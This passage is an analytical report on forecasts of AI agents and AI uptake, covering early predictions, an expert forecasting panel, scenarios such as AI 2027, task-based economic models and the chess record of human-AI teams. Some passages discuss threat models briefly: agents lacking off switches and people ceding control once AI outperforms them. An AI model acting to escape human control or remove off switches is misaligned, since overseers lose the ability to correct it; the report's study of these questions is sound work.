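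Shneiderman was badly wrong about language. He concluded that natural-language and human-like interfaces were not the future of computing, because companies had withdrawn their natural-language products and Microsoft's human-like helper, Bob, had failed. Those failures showed only that the programs of the time were poor at conversation. He also argued that human-like software deceives users and weakens their sense of responsibility, which could be true even if it sells well. Maes didn't foresee chatbots either, and called it a misconception that agents need a human-like character. An audience member came closer than either, citing research at Stanford that people can't help treating a talking computer as human.

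Shneiderman looks farsighted about supervision. He complained that the organizers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include it as a topic. Maes thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right, so as a safeguard she worked on tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as suggesting a web page. Companies have since gone well beyond such tasks, with agents that buy things and send emails.

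A group advising the European Commission soon commissioned stories about life with agents, published as *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001). In its four scenarios, developed with 35 experts, computers are hidden in clothes, walls and cars and respond to whoever is present. In one, a 32-year-old called Dimitrios has coffee with his boss while a device in his clothes answers his calls in his own voice. It tries to put off his wife, who hates the device, then classes her call as urgent and rings him. Meanwhile it sends a stranger's device the location of a heart medicine that Dimitrios also takes, without revealing who he is.

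Ducatel and colleagues stated that the scenarios were "not predictions", although they aimed at products that would reach the market around 2010. The scenarios could also attract interest in research whether or not they came true. *Scenarios for the future set to stimulate interest in FP6*, an item from the Commission's research news service, CORDIS, describes how a British advisory service used them to interest companies in a research program worth 3.6 billion euros.

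As a forecast for 2010, Dimitrios's story was at least 15 years early. His device had to understand speech in everyday surroundings, which Ducatel and colleagues didn't expect by 2010. They still expected his scenario sooner than Carmen's, in which she asks a computer to find her a shared ride to work, because they thought hers would need sensors and databases across a whole city. In fact the shared ride came first. BlaBlaCar and Uber were both matching drivers with passengers by 2010, using little more than websites and phones. The forecasters had overestimated how much infrastructure Carmen's ride would need and underestimated how hard it would be for Dimitrios's device to hold a conversation with his wife.

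Their experts also insisted that ordinary people should have an "off switch" within reach. Some agents in the AI Agent Index still had no documented off switch.

### Scoring predictions in bulk

A few famous forecasts are a biased sample, because people remember Licklider and Engelbart partly for having been right. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, tried to avoid this problem in *The track record of futurists seems fine*. He had the research group Arb check predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, three science-fiction writers whose fame didn't depend on getting the future right, and he concluded that their record seemed fine.

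Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, tested the predictions for 2009 and 2019 that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in a 1999 book. For *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020), Armstrong collected 3,078 judgments from 34 volunteers, 24 of whom graded all 105 predictions for that year. More than half were rated strongly wrong. In Armstrong's earlier assessment, about half of the predictions for 2009 had been right, which he considered pretty good for ten years ahead.

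This suggests that forecasts get much worse between ten and twenty years ahead, though it is only one man's record. Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 about how people would use computers were also uneven. He expected displays in glasses and contact lenses to be the main way people communicated with each other and with computers, which was clearly wrong. He also expected people to be starting relationships with "automated personalities" as companions, teachers and lovers. That was roughly right, as the companion app Replika had been available since 2017.

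The scores depend heavily on how graders read the wording. A comment under *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong's post on Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, points out that "X is Y" could mean that X is always Y, usually Y, or Y at least once. Kurzweil graded his own predictions for that year and put his accuracy at 86%. The programmer Dan Luu, who checked a number of well-known futurists, gave the physicist Michio Kaku 3% but found John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Today's expert panels can avoid some of these problems by agreeing beforehand on what would count as a correct prediction.

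### Conversation, company and ownership

Most of these forecasters imagined an assistant or a partner, but hardly any imagined one that could talk about anything. Licklider wanted a speech recognizer with about 2,000 words, half of them technical terms, and thought it might take five years. In 1976 one of the best systems could handle about 1,000 words. He also thought the gap between human and computer language might be the most serious obstacle, because people give each other goals while computers needed every step spelled out. Like the others, though, he expected engineers to build in one ability at a time. General conversation came instead from training a single model on enormous amounts of text, so the same product could help with a tax return or discuss a divorce.

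That also made it easy to use the product for company, which few of the forecasters had considered. Licklider and Engelbart were thinking about professionals at work, and Maes mostly about finding and buying things. Ducatel and colleagues did write about loneliness and friendship, but Dimitrios's device relieves loneliness by introducing people to each other. Kurzweil did consider it, and the others could have drawn on some evidence, since users had confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's very simple chatbot, in the 1960s.

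Few earlier researchers asked who would own the systems. Licklider wrote only that users would share the cost of the thinking centers. Ducatel and colleagues came closest, in notes to a scenario about a business traveler called Maria. She leases her agents from one large company and could get locked in, because they have learned her preferences and she can't take them with her. In the notes, the United States also captures a boom in agent companies because it has better agent technology and more risk capital. Burgelman, one of the compilers, later recalled that European policy makers had wanted their own vision instead of the mainly American one. Muse and Dots, the personal agents that reached a mass market in 2026, both came from American companies.

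Maes compared a software agent to a travel agent, who books tickets for customers and knows what they like. Travel agents have often earned commissions from the airlines and hotels they recommend, and Muse belongs to a company that makes most of its money from advertising.

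## How is the uptake of AI forecast today, and how accurate are the forecasts?

Kurzweil's graders had to guess what some of his predictions meant, because nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as correct. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tries to avoid this by choosing the statistic that will settle each question before anyone answers it. Other forecasters write scenarios, build economic models from the tasks people do at work, or survey people without planning to score their answers. Forecasters now use all of these methods to predict how widely people will use AI, and the institute's forecasts are the easiest to compare with data.

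### A panel with questions that can be scored

The institute started its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) presented the first results that November. Every month, the institute sends a new survey to the panel's 339 experts, who include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists. It puts the same questions to members of the public and to "superforecasters", most of whom finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

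For each question, the institute picks a quantity, a date and a source that will supply the answer. The question about work is what share of American work hours generative AI will assist, as measured by a future edition of a study from the St. Louis Fed (part of the US central bank) or a similar one. Panelists give a middle estimate, which they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below. On many questions they also give a low estimate, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls below it, and a high estimate, with a 25% chance that the outcome falls above it. They also explain their reasons. The institute reports the median of the middle estimates, so a few extreme answers hardly affect it. Once enough statistics have been published, the institute can check whether about a quarter of outcomes fell below the panelists' low estimates, as they should have.

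The median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of work hours in 2030, while the public's median was 10%. *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a prediction-market page that quotes the panel, gives the experts' figures for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, gives the experts' 2030 forecast as 80%. The 80% must be a mistake, since the report gives the same 10% for the public and the panel's own paper gives 18% throughout.

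LEAP also asked what share of American adults would report using AI at least once a day for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or a simulated relationship. The baseline was 6%. The median expert expected 10% in 2027, 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040, while the public expected 20% in 2040. The experts' forecasts rise steadily by about 1.5 percentage points a year, whereas they expected the yearly gains in AI use at work to grow.

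These medians are highly uncertain. The median expert's low estimate for work hours in 2030 was 9%, half the middle estimate. Across all questions that allowed such ranges, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half the variation to experts' uncertainty about their own answers and half to disagreement between experts.

The method works only for things that somebody will keep measuring, and those measures can be coarse. The companionship question, for example, doesn't distinguish a person who vents to a chatbot for five minutes each evening from one who considers it their spouse. The institute chose its experts largely for prominence, because policymakers would be likely to consult them, but prominent people aren't necessarily good forecasters. The institute can identify the good forecasters among them only after enough questions have resolved.

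### Revisions and a correction

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated one of its first questions, about how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. On its ten-level scale, level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as the credit card, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of these experts who thought level 8 most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

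A survey that summer came closer to measuring how much people depend on AI. It asked experts how much money the average American chatbot user would want to give up AI for a month. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert's answer was about $450 in 2026, and $1,500 in 2030 if AI progresses rapidly. Some panelists noted that a minority of heavy users would want enormous sums, which pulls the average up, so it reveals little about the typical user.

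"Rapid" progress refers to a first-survey question that the institute later had to reinterpret. Respondents read descriptions of a slow, a moderate and a rapid path for AI capabilities up to the end of 2030, and estimated what share of LEAP panelists would eventually choose each one as the best match. The average estimate for the rapid path was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues at first reported as a 23% chance that rapid progress would happen.

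But a predicted share of votes is not a probability. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance of a breakthrough so obvious that every panelist would vote "rapid", and otherwise expects no such votes. Another is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 23% of panelists will vote "rapid". Both might answer 23%, although the second sees no chance that most panelists will vote that way. The blogger titotal explained the error in full, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected both the report and the announcement, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*. The figure is now described as the share of panelists who the average expert expects will choose the rapid path.

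Critics also complained that the slowest path was too fast. In it, by 2030, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots could load a dishwasher. Panelists who expected less progress had no better option. A co-author of the paper, who wasn't speaking for the institute, replied that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too. That is fair, but a scale that starts so high may still have biased answers toward faster progress.

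This doesn't affect the 18%, because the institute told panelists to consider only what AI could do on each path and to ignore adoption. It matters more for later surveys, such as the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which asked for separate forecasts under different paths.

### Work hours so far

The statistic behind the work-hours question comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who survey a representative sample of American adults under 65 every quarter. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog post *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that generative AI assisted 4.1% of work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026.

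If the series began in the third quarter of 2024, the share rose 2.2 points in seven quarters, or 0.31 points a quarter. Another 18 quarters at that pace, through the end of 2030, would add 5.7 points and bring the share to about 12%. If the share instead keeps growing by the same percentage, about 28% a year, it would reach about 19% by then. Murphy and colleagues date the initial 4.1% share to November 2024, and starting one quarter later would raise the two results to about 13% and 23%.

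The panel's 18% is therefore plausible only if growth keeps compounding for another four and a half years. Its forecast of 8% for 2027 looks more likely to be right, since linear growth would give 8.2% by the end of that year and compound growth would give 9.1%.

This agreement is partly luck. The institute had shown panelists a baseline of 2%, from an early version of the economists' paper. A later version put the share between 1.6% and 6.6%, a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. To get from 2% in late 2024 to 18% at the end of 2030, the share would have to grow by about 43% a year. It has grown by around 28% a year, or 33% with the later starting date. Panelists who reasoned from the 2% baseline therefore started much too low and expected much faster growth than has occurred, and the two errors roughly cancel. Nobody knows what the panel would have forecast from a baseline of 4.1%. A panelist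 who expected the share to multiply by nine would have said 37%, and one who expected it to gain 16 points would have said 20%.

In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers in the survey had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. If those users work average hours, AI assists with about 16% of their work time (6.3 divided by 39.2). So even if every American worker used AI as intensively as today's users do, the overall share would fall short of 18%. If 70% of workers used it, they would need to use it for about a quarter of their work time to reach 18%. The share of users' hours assisted by AI has risen slowly, from about 14.5% to 16%.

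A bigger problem is that an "assisted hour" measures augmentation, the time a person spends working with AI. When an employee hands a whole job to an agent and does something else, the agent's work may not appear in the survey. At Anthropic, where agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked, a survey of employees' assisted hours could never go above 100%. If agents replace assistants in many offices, the share of assisted hours could level off while AI does more of the work, and the panel's forecast could be wrong for a reason unrelated to slow uptake.

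### A Millennium Prize problem within about a year

LEAP's forecasts of capability have fared differently. In one survey, experts estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Only one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize, had been solved at the time. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts took the survey between August 18 and September 15, 2025. Their median answer was 60%, with a quarter of the experts above 81% and a quarter below 30%.

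In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. As Quanta Magazine explains, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a tiny part of a fluid could begin to flow infinitely fast under these equations, and the answer is yes. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumors circulated about where the proof had come from and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

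A second solution followed on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude". The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

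The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. A 60% forecast for something that happens scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, so it is not a bad forecast.

The panel got the timing wrong. If the chance of a solution were the same every year, 60% by the end of 2040 would imply only about 6% in the first year. Most experts presumably expected the chance to rise as AI improved, which would make the first-year figure even lower.

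Other forecasts have had the same problem. In the spring of 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task, measured in human working time, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that participants in a 2022 tournament underestimated AI's scores on three well-known tests, and that superforecasters underestimated them most.

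### Why ability outran its forecast and use did not

A forecast about a Millennium problem depends on the best result anyone achieves, so one system has to succeed only once. The share of work hours is an average over the whole American workforce, so a spectacular success in one office barely changes it. A best result can therefore surprise forecasters more easily than a national average, which seldom jumps.

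Checking is also much easier in mathematics. Volunteers verified Alpöge's proof in about a day, although *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that no human-readable paper existed and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Hospitals and law firms have no program that can certify a diagnosis or a contract in this way, so someone has to read the AI's work. There is little reason to switch to AI as long as checking its work takes nearly as much time as doing the work.

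People also have to change how they work. A worker must find out which tasks AI is good at, get permission to use it and build it into a routine, and an employer may have to reorganize a department before it sees much benefit. OpenAI's model produced its proof without any such change. Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, which collects forecasts from a large online crowd, reports that only 15% of workers used AI daily in May 2026.

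We can't yet conclude, though, that experts are good at forecasting uptake. The work-hours forecast is a single question that hasn't resolved, and the panel started from the wrong baseline. Morris and colleagues' forecast about personal agents also concerned uptake, and it was much too late. Perhaps the difference is that they were predicting when a form of use would first become viable. A company can launch a product as soon as it barely works, so a first appearance can surprise forecasters as much as a proof can. How deeply people use the product a few years later depends on millions of separate decisions, which probably makes it easier to extrapolate.

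### Scenarios and what they assume about use

A scenario describes one possible future in enough detail for people to plan around it. A team usually begins by listing the most important factors it can't predict. It picks an outcome for each, checks that the outcomes could occur together, and writes a story of how they came about. It repeats this with other outcomes, and can then ask how a policy would turn out in each story.

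The UK Government Office for Science used this method for its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2023). Its five uncertainties were AI's capability, who owns and has access to it, its safety, how much people use it and for what, and international politics. Because use was separate from capability, the office could write one scenario in which fairly narrow systems automate enough jobs to cause a public backlash, and another, "AI disappoints", in which many businesses struggle to use AI effectively. Even with only two possible values for each uncertainty, there would be 32 combinations. The office published five scenarios, so its judgment determined which futures officials would think about.

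The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published scenarios ranging from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff. The scenarios differ mainly in how fast AI advances and who controls it, and less in how readily ordinary people and firms adopt it.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three coauthors published in April 2025, tells one story with two endings. A fictional company uses AI to automate its own research, each generation of systems helps build the next, and by the end of 2027 the systems far surpass human researchers. The public also uses AI more and more, but the outcome requires thorough adoption only by the company that makes the AI.

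In the same month, Arvind Narayanan, who also coauthored the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*. They treat inventing a method, turning it into products, and the spread of those products through the economy as separate stages. They expect the last stage to take decades, because it did with earlier technologies. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI use to spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and they expect people to keep control of AI as they do of other technologies.

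The slow rise in work hours spent using AI fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but it hardly counts against *AI 2027*. If a few thousand researchers at one company had automated most of their work, the national average would barely move. Distinguishing the two views would require measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the leading companies, which a survey of ordinary workers can't do.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), from the *AI 2027* team, forecasts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The team used to rely on METR's measurements of task length, but it was unclear what length would correspond to that point. Their favorite method now starts from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' engineers. They estimate how long uplift minus 1 takes to double, since an uplift of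 1 means no speedup. In a hypothetical example, if engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift minus 1 is 0.5. After three doublings it would be 4, so they would work five times as fast. Another new method uses revenue, so the team now forecasts a capability partly from how much customers pay to use AI. In August 2026 they reported that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

The two camps also found that they disagreed less than their titles suggest. In a joint article in late 2025, members of both agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until much more general and capable systems arrived, and that such systems would not be normal if companies developed and deployed them soon. They disagree mainly about whether that will happen, and LEAP's experts expect such systems later than *AI 2027* does. In spring 2026, the median expert thought there was an 80% chance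 that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median forecast for the date was 2050.

### Economic models built from tasks

Stories like these rarely specify how much a given amount of AI use would change output or wages. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built to calculate this, which underlies Anthropic's interactive scenarios. The model represents the economy as a huge number of individual pieces of work, such as one contract review or one patient's medical history.

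The calculation starts with *m*, the share of work made up of tasks AI can affect. Multiplying *m* by *d*, the share of instances of those tasks that people actually do with AI, gives the share of all work done with AI. Multiplying that by *a*, the productivity gain on each instance, gives the quantity that determines how much AI raises output. The calculation also assumes a split of AI use between automation and augmentation. Workers who lose their jobs to automation have to find others, often in a different occupation, and are unemployed in the meantime.

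| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can affect (*m*) | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of it done with AI (*d*) | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| All work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of AI use that automates | | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |

In the extreme scenario, GDP is growing by 15% a year by 2030, but nearly one in five workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs is unemployed.

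The model doesn't forecast uptake. The values of *d* for 2030 are assumptions, and so is the division between augmentation and automation. Korinek and colleagues say that the scenarios are not predictions, and they attach no probabilities to them. The model can still show how much the boost to output depends on use. If AI reached its extreme capability but people used it only as much as in the modest scenario, *m* × *d* would be 10% instead of 30%, and the boost would be roughly a third as large. Korinek told NPR (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact*, 2026) that amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it.

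The starting values are rough. Korinek and colleagues note that 18% of American firms used AI in late 2025, but they set *d* at 10% because those firms use it for only some of their work. For *m*, they use a measure from Anthropic's *Labor market impacts*, which counts a task only if AI could speed it up and people already use AI for it at work. But the 2030 values of *m* come from ratings of what AI could feasibly do, so part of the increase in *m* between 2026 and 2030 may come from switching from a measure of use to a measure of capability.

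The work-hours series gives a crude check on the pace. The share of work done with AI grows by about 35% a year in the modest scenario, 85% in the substantial one and 140% in the extreme one. Assisted hours have been growing by 28% to 33%, which suggests that the United States is roughly on the modest path. But assisted hours and pieces of work are different units, as the gap between 6.3% and 1.4% shows, and the survey may miss what agents do alone. Korinek and colleagues also find that their scenarios hardly diverge before 2028, so a slow start doesn't rule out the extreme one.

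They compare the extreme scenario with work on growth driven by AGI, including *AI 2027*, but their model leaves out some of the feedback that makes progress in *AI 2027* so fast, in which AI research produces better AI. They acknowledge that the model can't generate an explosion of progress and probably underestimates AI's effect on innovation. The model also leaves out robots.

### Asking people what they expect

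Elon University in North Carolina has canvassed technology experts about the future of the internet for about two decades, often with the Pew Research Center. The organizers invite people they consider knowledgeable, ask a broad question and publish the written answers. Contributors can raise matters the organizers hadn't thought of, which they couldn't do if asked a narrow question, such as one about work hours. But those who reply may be the people with the strongest opinions, so counting their views doesn't show what experts in general believe. Most of the answers are also too vague to score later.

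LEAP also collects some opinions of this kind, which no statistic can prove right or wrong. In spring 2026, 73% of its experts thought AI would make Americans better at solving problems over the next 20 years, and 68% thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Among the public, a similar share (67%) expected AI to make Americans worse at forming relationships, but only 49% expected it to make them better at solving problems.

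A representative sample solves the problem of who replies, but answers still depend heavily on the question. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how disruptive it would be. When they put the median answers into their model, the result was close to the substantial scenario, with GDP about 8% higher by 2030. In LEAP, the American public answered like the skeptics, expecting AI to assist with only 10% of work hours. Wording made an even greater difference in an earlier survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

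Forecasters' written reasons may be more useful than their numbers. Some Metaculus forecasters say that many workers think of AI only as chatbots and don't realize how many of their everyday tools contain it. If so, the work-hours series understates AI use, and the error will probably grow as companies build AI into ordinary software.

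## How long will people working with AI outperform AI working alone?

LEAP's question about work hours covers the time people spend working with AI, so a high forecast assumes that people will still be involved. Law, habit or caution could keep them involved, but otherwise an employer has a reason to include a person only while that person and the AI together do better than the AI alone. *Cyborg Periods* (Kulveit and Hadshar, 2023) calls this stage a cyborg period and argues that a lot depends on when each field passes through it.

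### Three periods in each field

In what Kulveit and Hadshar call the *human period*, people clearly outperform AI, which helps them a little at most. In the *cyborg period*, people and AI have different strengths, and a team of both outperforms either alone. In the *AI period*, AI alone does about as well as a team, because what people add is "negligible to negative".

Each field moves through these periods at its own pace. In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar placed alignment research and high-level decisions in organizations in the human period. They placed programming, trading and visual art in the cyborg period, and chess, Go and shogi in the AI period. Some fields might never reach the AI period, and others might jump straight to it. "Cyborg" refers here to results, not to how closely people and AI work together. A lawyer who swaps drafts with an AI assistant once a day could be in a cyborg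 period without anything like cyborg coupling.

Kulveit and Hadshar think these periods could be pivotal even if they are brief. People with AI can do more than people could before, and they have a better idea of what very advanced AI will be like. Companies will probably make their most important decisions about deploying AI at this stage. Once AI is clearly more powerful than people, it may be too late to change course. The extra power could also do harm, for instance by giving some people much more power than others.

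The "too late" part also depends on the assumption that competition or convenience will lead people to give up control. Chess engines can beat every human player, but this gives them no power over people. When human help no longer improves AI's work in a field, people lose one reason to stay involved, but they can keep the final say if they accept somewhat worse results.

### Which field goes first

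The order matters because progress in one field changes what people can do about the others. If AI becomes very good at helping rivals find terms they can all accept before it can do AI research by itself, governments and companies could use these fairly narrow systems to agree on limits for more powerful ones. If AI can do the research first, the powerful systems may arrive before anyone has agreed on limits. Kulveit and Hadshar suggest that speeding up alignment research relative to other AI research is another way to reduce the risk.

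Kulveit and Hadshar also describe a less welcome order, in which AI research and the spread of new ideas speed up first. New ideologies might then lead governments to nationalize AI laboratories, or lead people to see handing power to AI as a virtue. They doubt that anyone can predict the order, so they think it is important to become very good at correcting course.

It may be hard to change the order on purpose. People now use the same general model to negotiate, write code and read research papers, so a company that improves it for one field usually improves it for the others. A government could still pay for products, training and trials in one field but not another.

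### Splitting $1,000

A comment under *Cyborg Periods* proposes a way to tell which period a field is in, based on how someone with $1,000 for a project should spend it to get the best result. In the human period, they should spend it all on human labor, and in the AI period, all on AI. In the cyborg period, they should spend some on each, even if the price of human labor or of AI changed about tenfold.

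This test is stricter than comparing a human-AI team with an AI alone, because the team usually costs more. Hiring a person who improves the result by 2% but doubles the cost may be a poor use of money if spending the same amount on extra computing would improve it by 5%.

### What people added to chess engines

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing together. The computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but for years afterward people could still help chess programs play better. *Freestyle* tournaments allowed any combination of people and computers. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) reported that two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one of these tournaments with three ordinary computers. In the final, they beat a grandmaster who also had computers and a strong colleague to help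 him.

Some of the grandmasters in the event had ratings 1,000 points above theirs. A player that far behind would be expected to score about one point in 300 games under the standard rating formula. Two versions of Hydra, a computer built with special chess hardware, had gone out before the quarter-finals, according to ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005).

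The winners explained their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They usually chose up to three candidate moves, from experience or because their engines agreed on them. Each of them explored different lines, and then they compared two engines' evaluations of the results. They knew which kinds of position each engine evaluated well. They could also see past the engines' "horizon", the point at which a program stops looking ahead. In one game of the final, nearly every engine recommended pushing a pawn. They moved their queen instead, because this would force their opponent to misplace his own queen before he could carry out his only sensible plan.

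Kasparov (2010) concluded in *The Chess Master and the Computer* that a weak player with a machine and a good process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse process. His conclusion became a popular argument that people would stay useful, but machines playing alone were already catching up with these teams. *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that a 32-processor computer playing alone had come first among 112 participants. *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007) reported that the computer came sixth in the final about a week later, and that a husband and wife with an engine won.

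Single tournaments involve luck, so measurements of the moves are better evidence. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Regan used a stronger engine from 2013 to grade 850 freestyle performances from 2005 to 2008 and 849 by computers alone in the same years. Freestyle players had 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched the stronger engine's choice of move. They did slightly worse than the computers on the size of their errors, mainly because a set of the computer matches had slower time limits. Extra computing time could apparently replace some of what people added.

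People kept their advantage longest in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, a correspondence world champion, described how that advantage ended in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023). In one of his earlier wins, the engines of the time recommended castling and keeping an extra pawn, which led to an endgame that was a certain draw. Edwards found a rook move that led to a winning endgame far beyond what they could calculate. Then engines based on neural networks became available, and within about two years such discoveries were very rare. He won his title with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error.

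Of the 136 games in the next world final, which ended in August 2025, 126 were draws, and the other ten were wins only because a former champion had died (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). Ten players shared the title. In many correspondence tournaments, about 98% of games are now draws (Nickel, 2025, *Not all draws are the same*). Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) points out that a program now even chooses between engines that disagree, which had been much of the human's job in freestyle chess.

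People therefore seem to have stopped adding to the engine's play in fast games some time between 2007 and 2017, when an engine alone won a large freestyle event, and in correspondence chess in the early 2020s. That is roughly 10 to 25 years after a machine first beat the world champion in a match. But the draws are weaker evidence than they seem, because if perfect play leads to a draw, a player who improves on the engine will still usually draw. Research has no such ceiling, so people might contribute to it for longer.

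### Why not just copy the engine?

Another commenter under *Cyborg Periods* doubted that chess had left the cyborg period. They argued that a person with an engine can't do worse than the engine, because the person can always play the move it recommends. This is true, but it only shows that the team can match the engine. A person who copies every move adds nothing and still has to be paid. One reply was that a million dollars' worth of extra computing would help more than the human does.

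The other reply is that people can add noise. They rarely copy all of an AI's answers, and those who sometimes overrule it need to know when to do so. Suppose that an AI is right 99% of the time and a person 81% of the time, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the person is right in 0.81 × 0.01, or about 0.8%, of cases, and only the AI is right in 0.99 × 0.19, or about 19%. So when exactly one of them is right, it is the person about 4% of the time. A person who can't tell which cases those are should never overrule the AI.

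Partial advice can also hinder an AI. *ASI-Bench* (2026) tested research agents with different amounts of human guidance. Agents without a full procedure used 25% to 30% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than agents with one. Telling an agent only the name of a method didn't necessarily help, because the agent had to stick to that method and still work out the details.

### Different errors, and knowing when to defer

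A team can beat its better member only if the two make different mistakes and someone can tell which one to trust. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows how much the second condition matters. People classified birds in photographs and looked for fake hotel reviews, with advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

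| | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

If the person's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.19 × 0.27, or 5%, of the birds, so someone who always knew which of them to trust would score 95%. For the reviews, both would be wrong 12% of the time, and that person would score 88%. Each team could have beaten its better member by about 15 points, but the bird team gained 9 and the review team lost 4. On the same assumption, people sided with the right answer in about 86% of disagreements over birds but only 60% over reviews, where always copying the AI would have been right 69% of the time.

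Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, measuring differences in standard deviations to compare experiments with different scoring. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. Teams did better than either alone by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to rely on themselves, which would explain this difference.

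Those experiments mostly used older AI that classified or predicted things. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and do the calculations. It combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found much the same pattern. Human-AI teams beat people working alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included a score for the AI working alone, which is needed to calculate the second figure. The new shortfall looks larger than the old one, but the margins of error overlap.

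Both averages come mainly from experiments that researchers could run easily, and *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test models already out of date. In nearly all of the older experiments, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision. Teams in the newer collection did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it makes sense, because a person who does only the parts they are better at has fewer chances to overrule the AI when it is correct.

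### Conversation, diagnosis and forecasting

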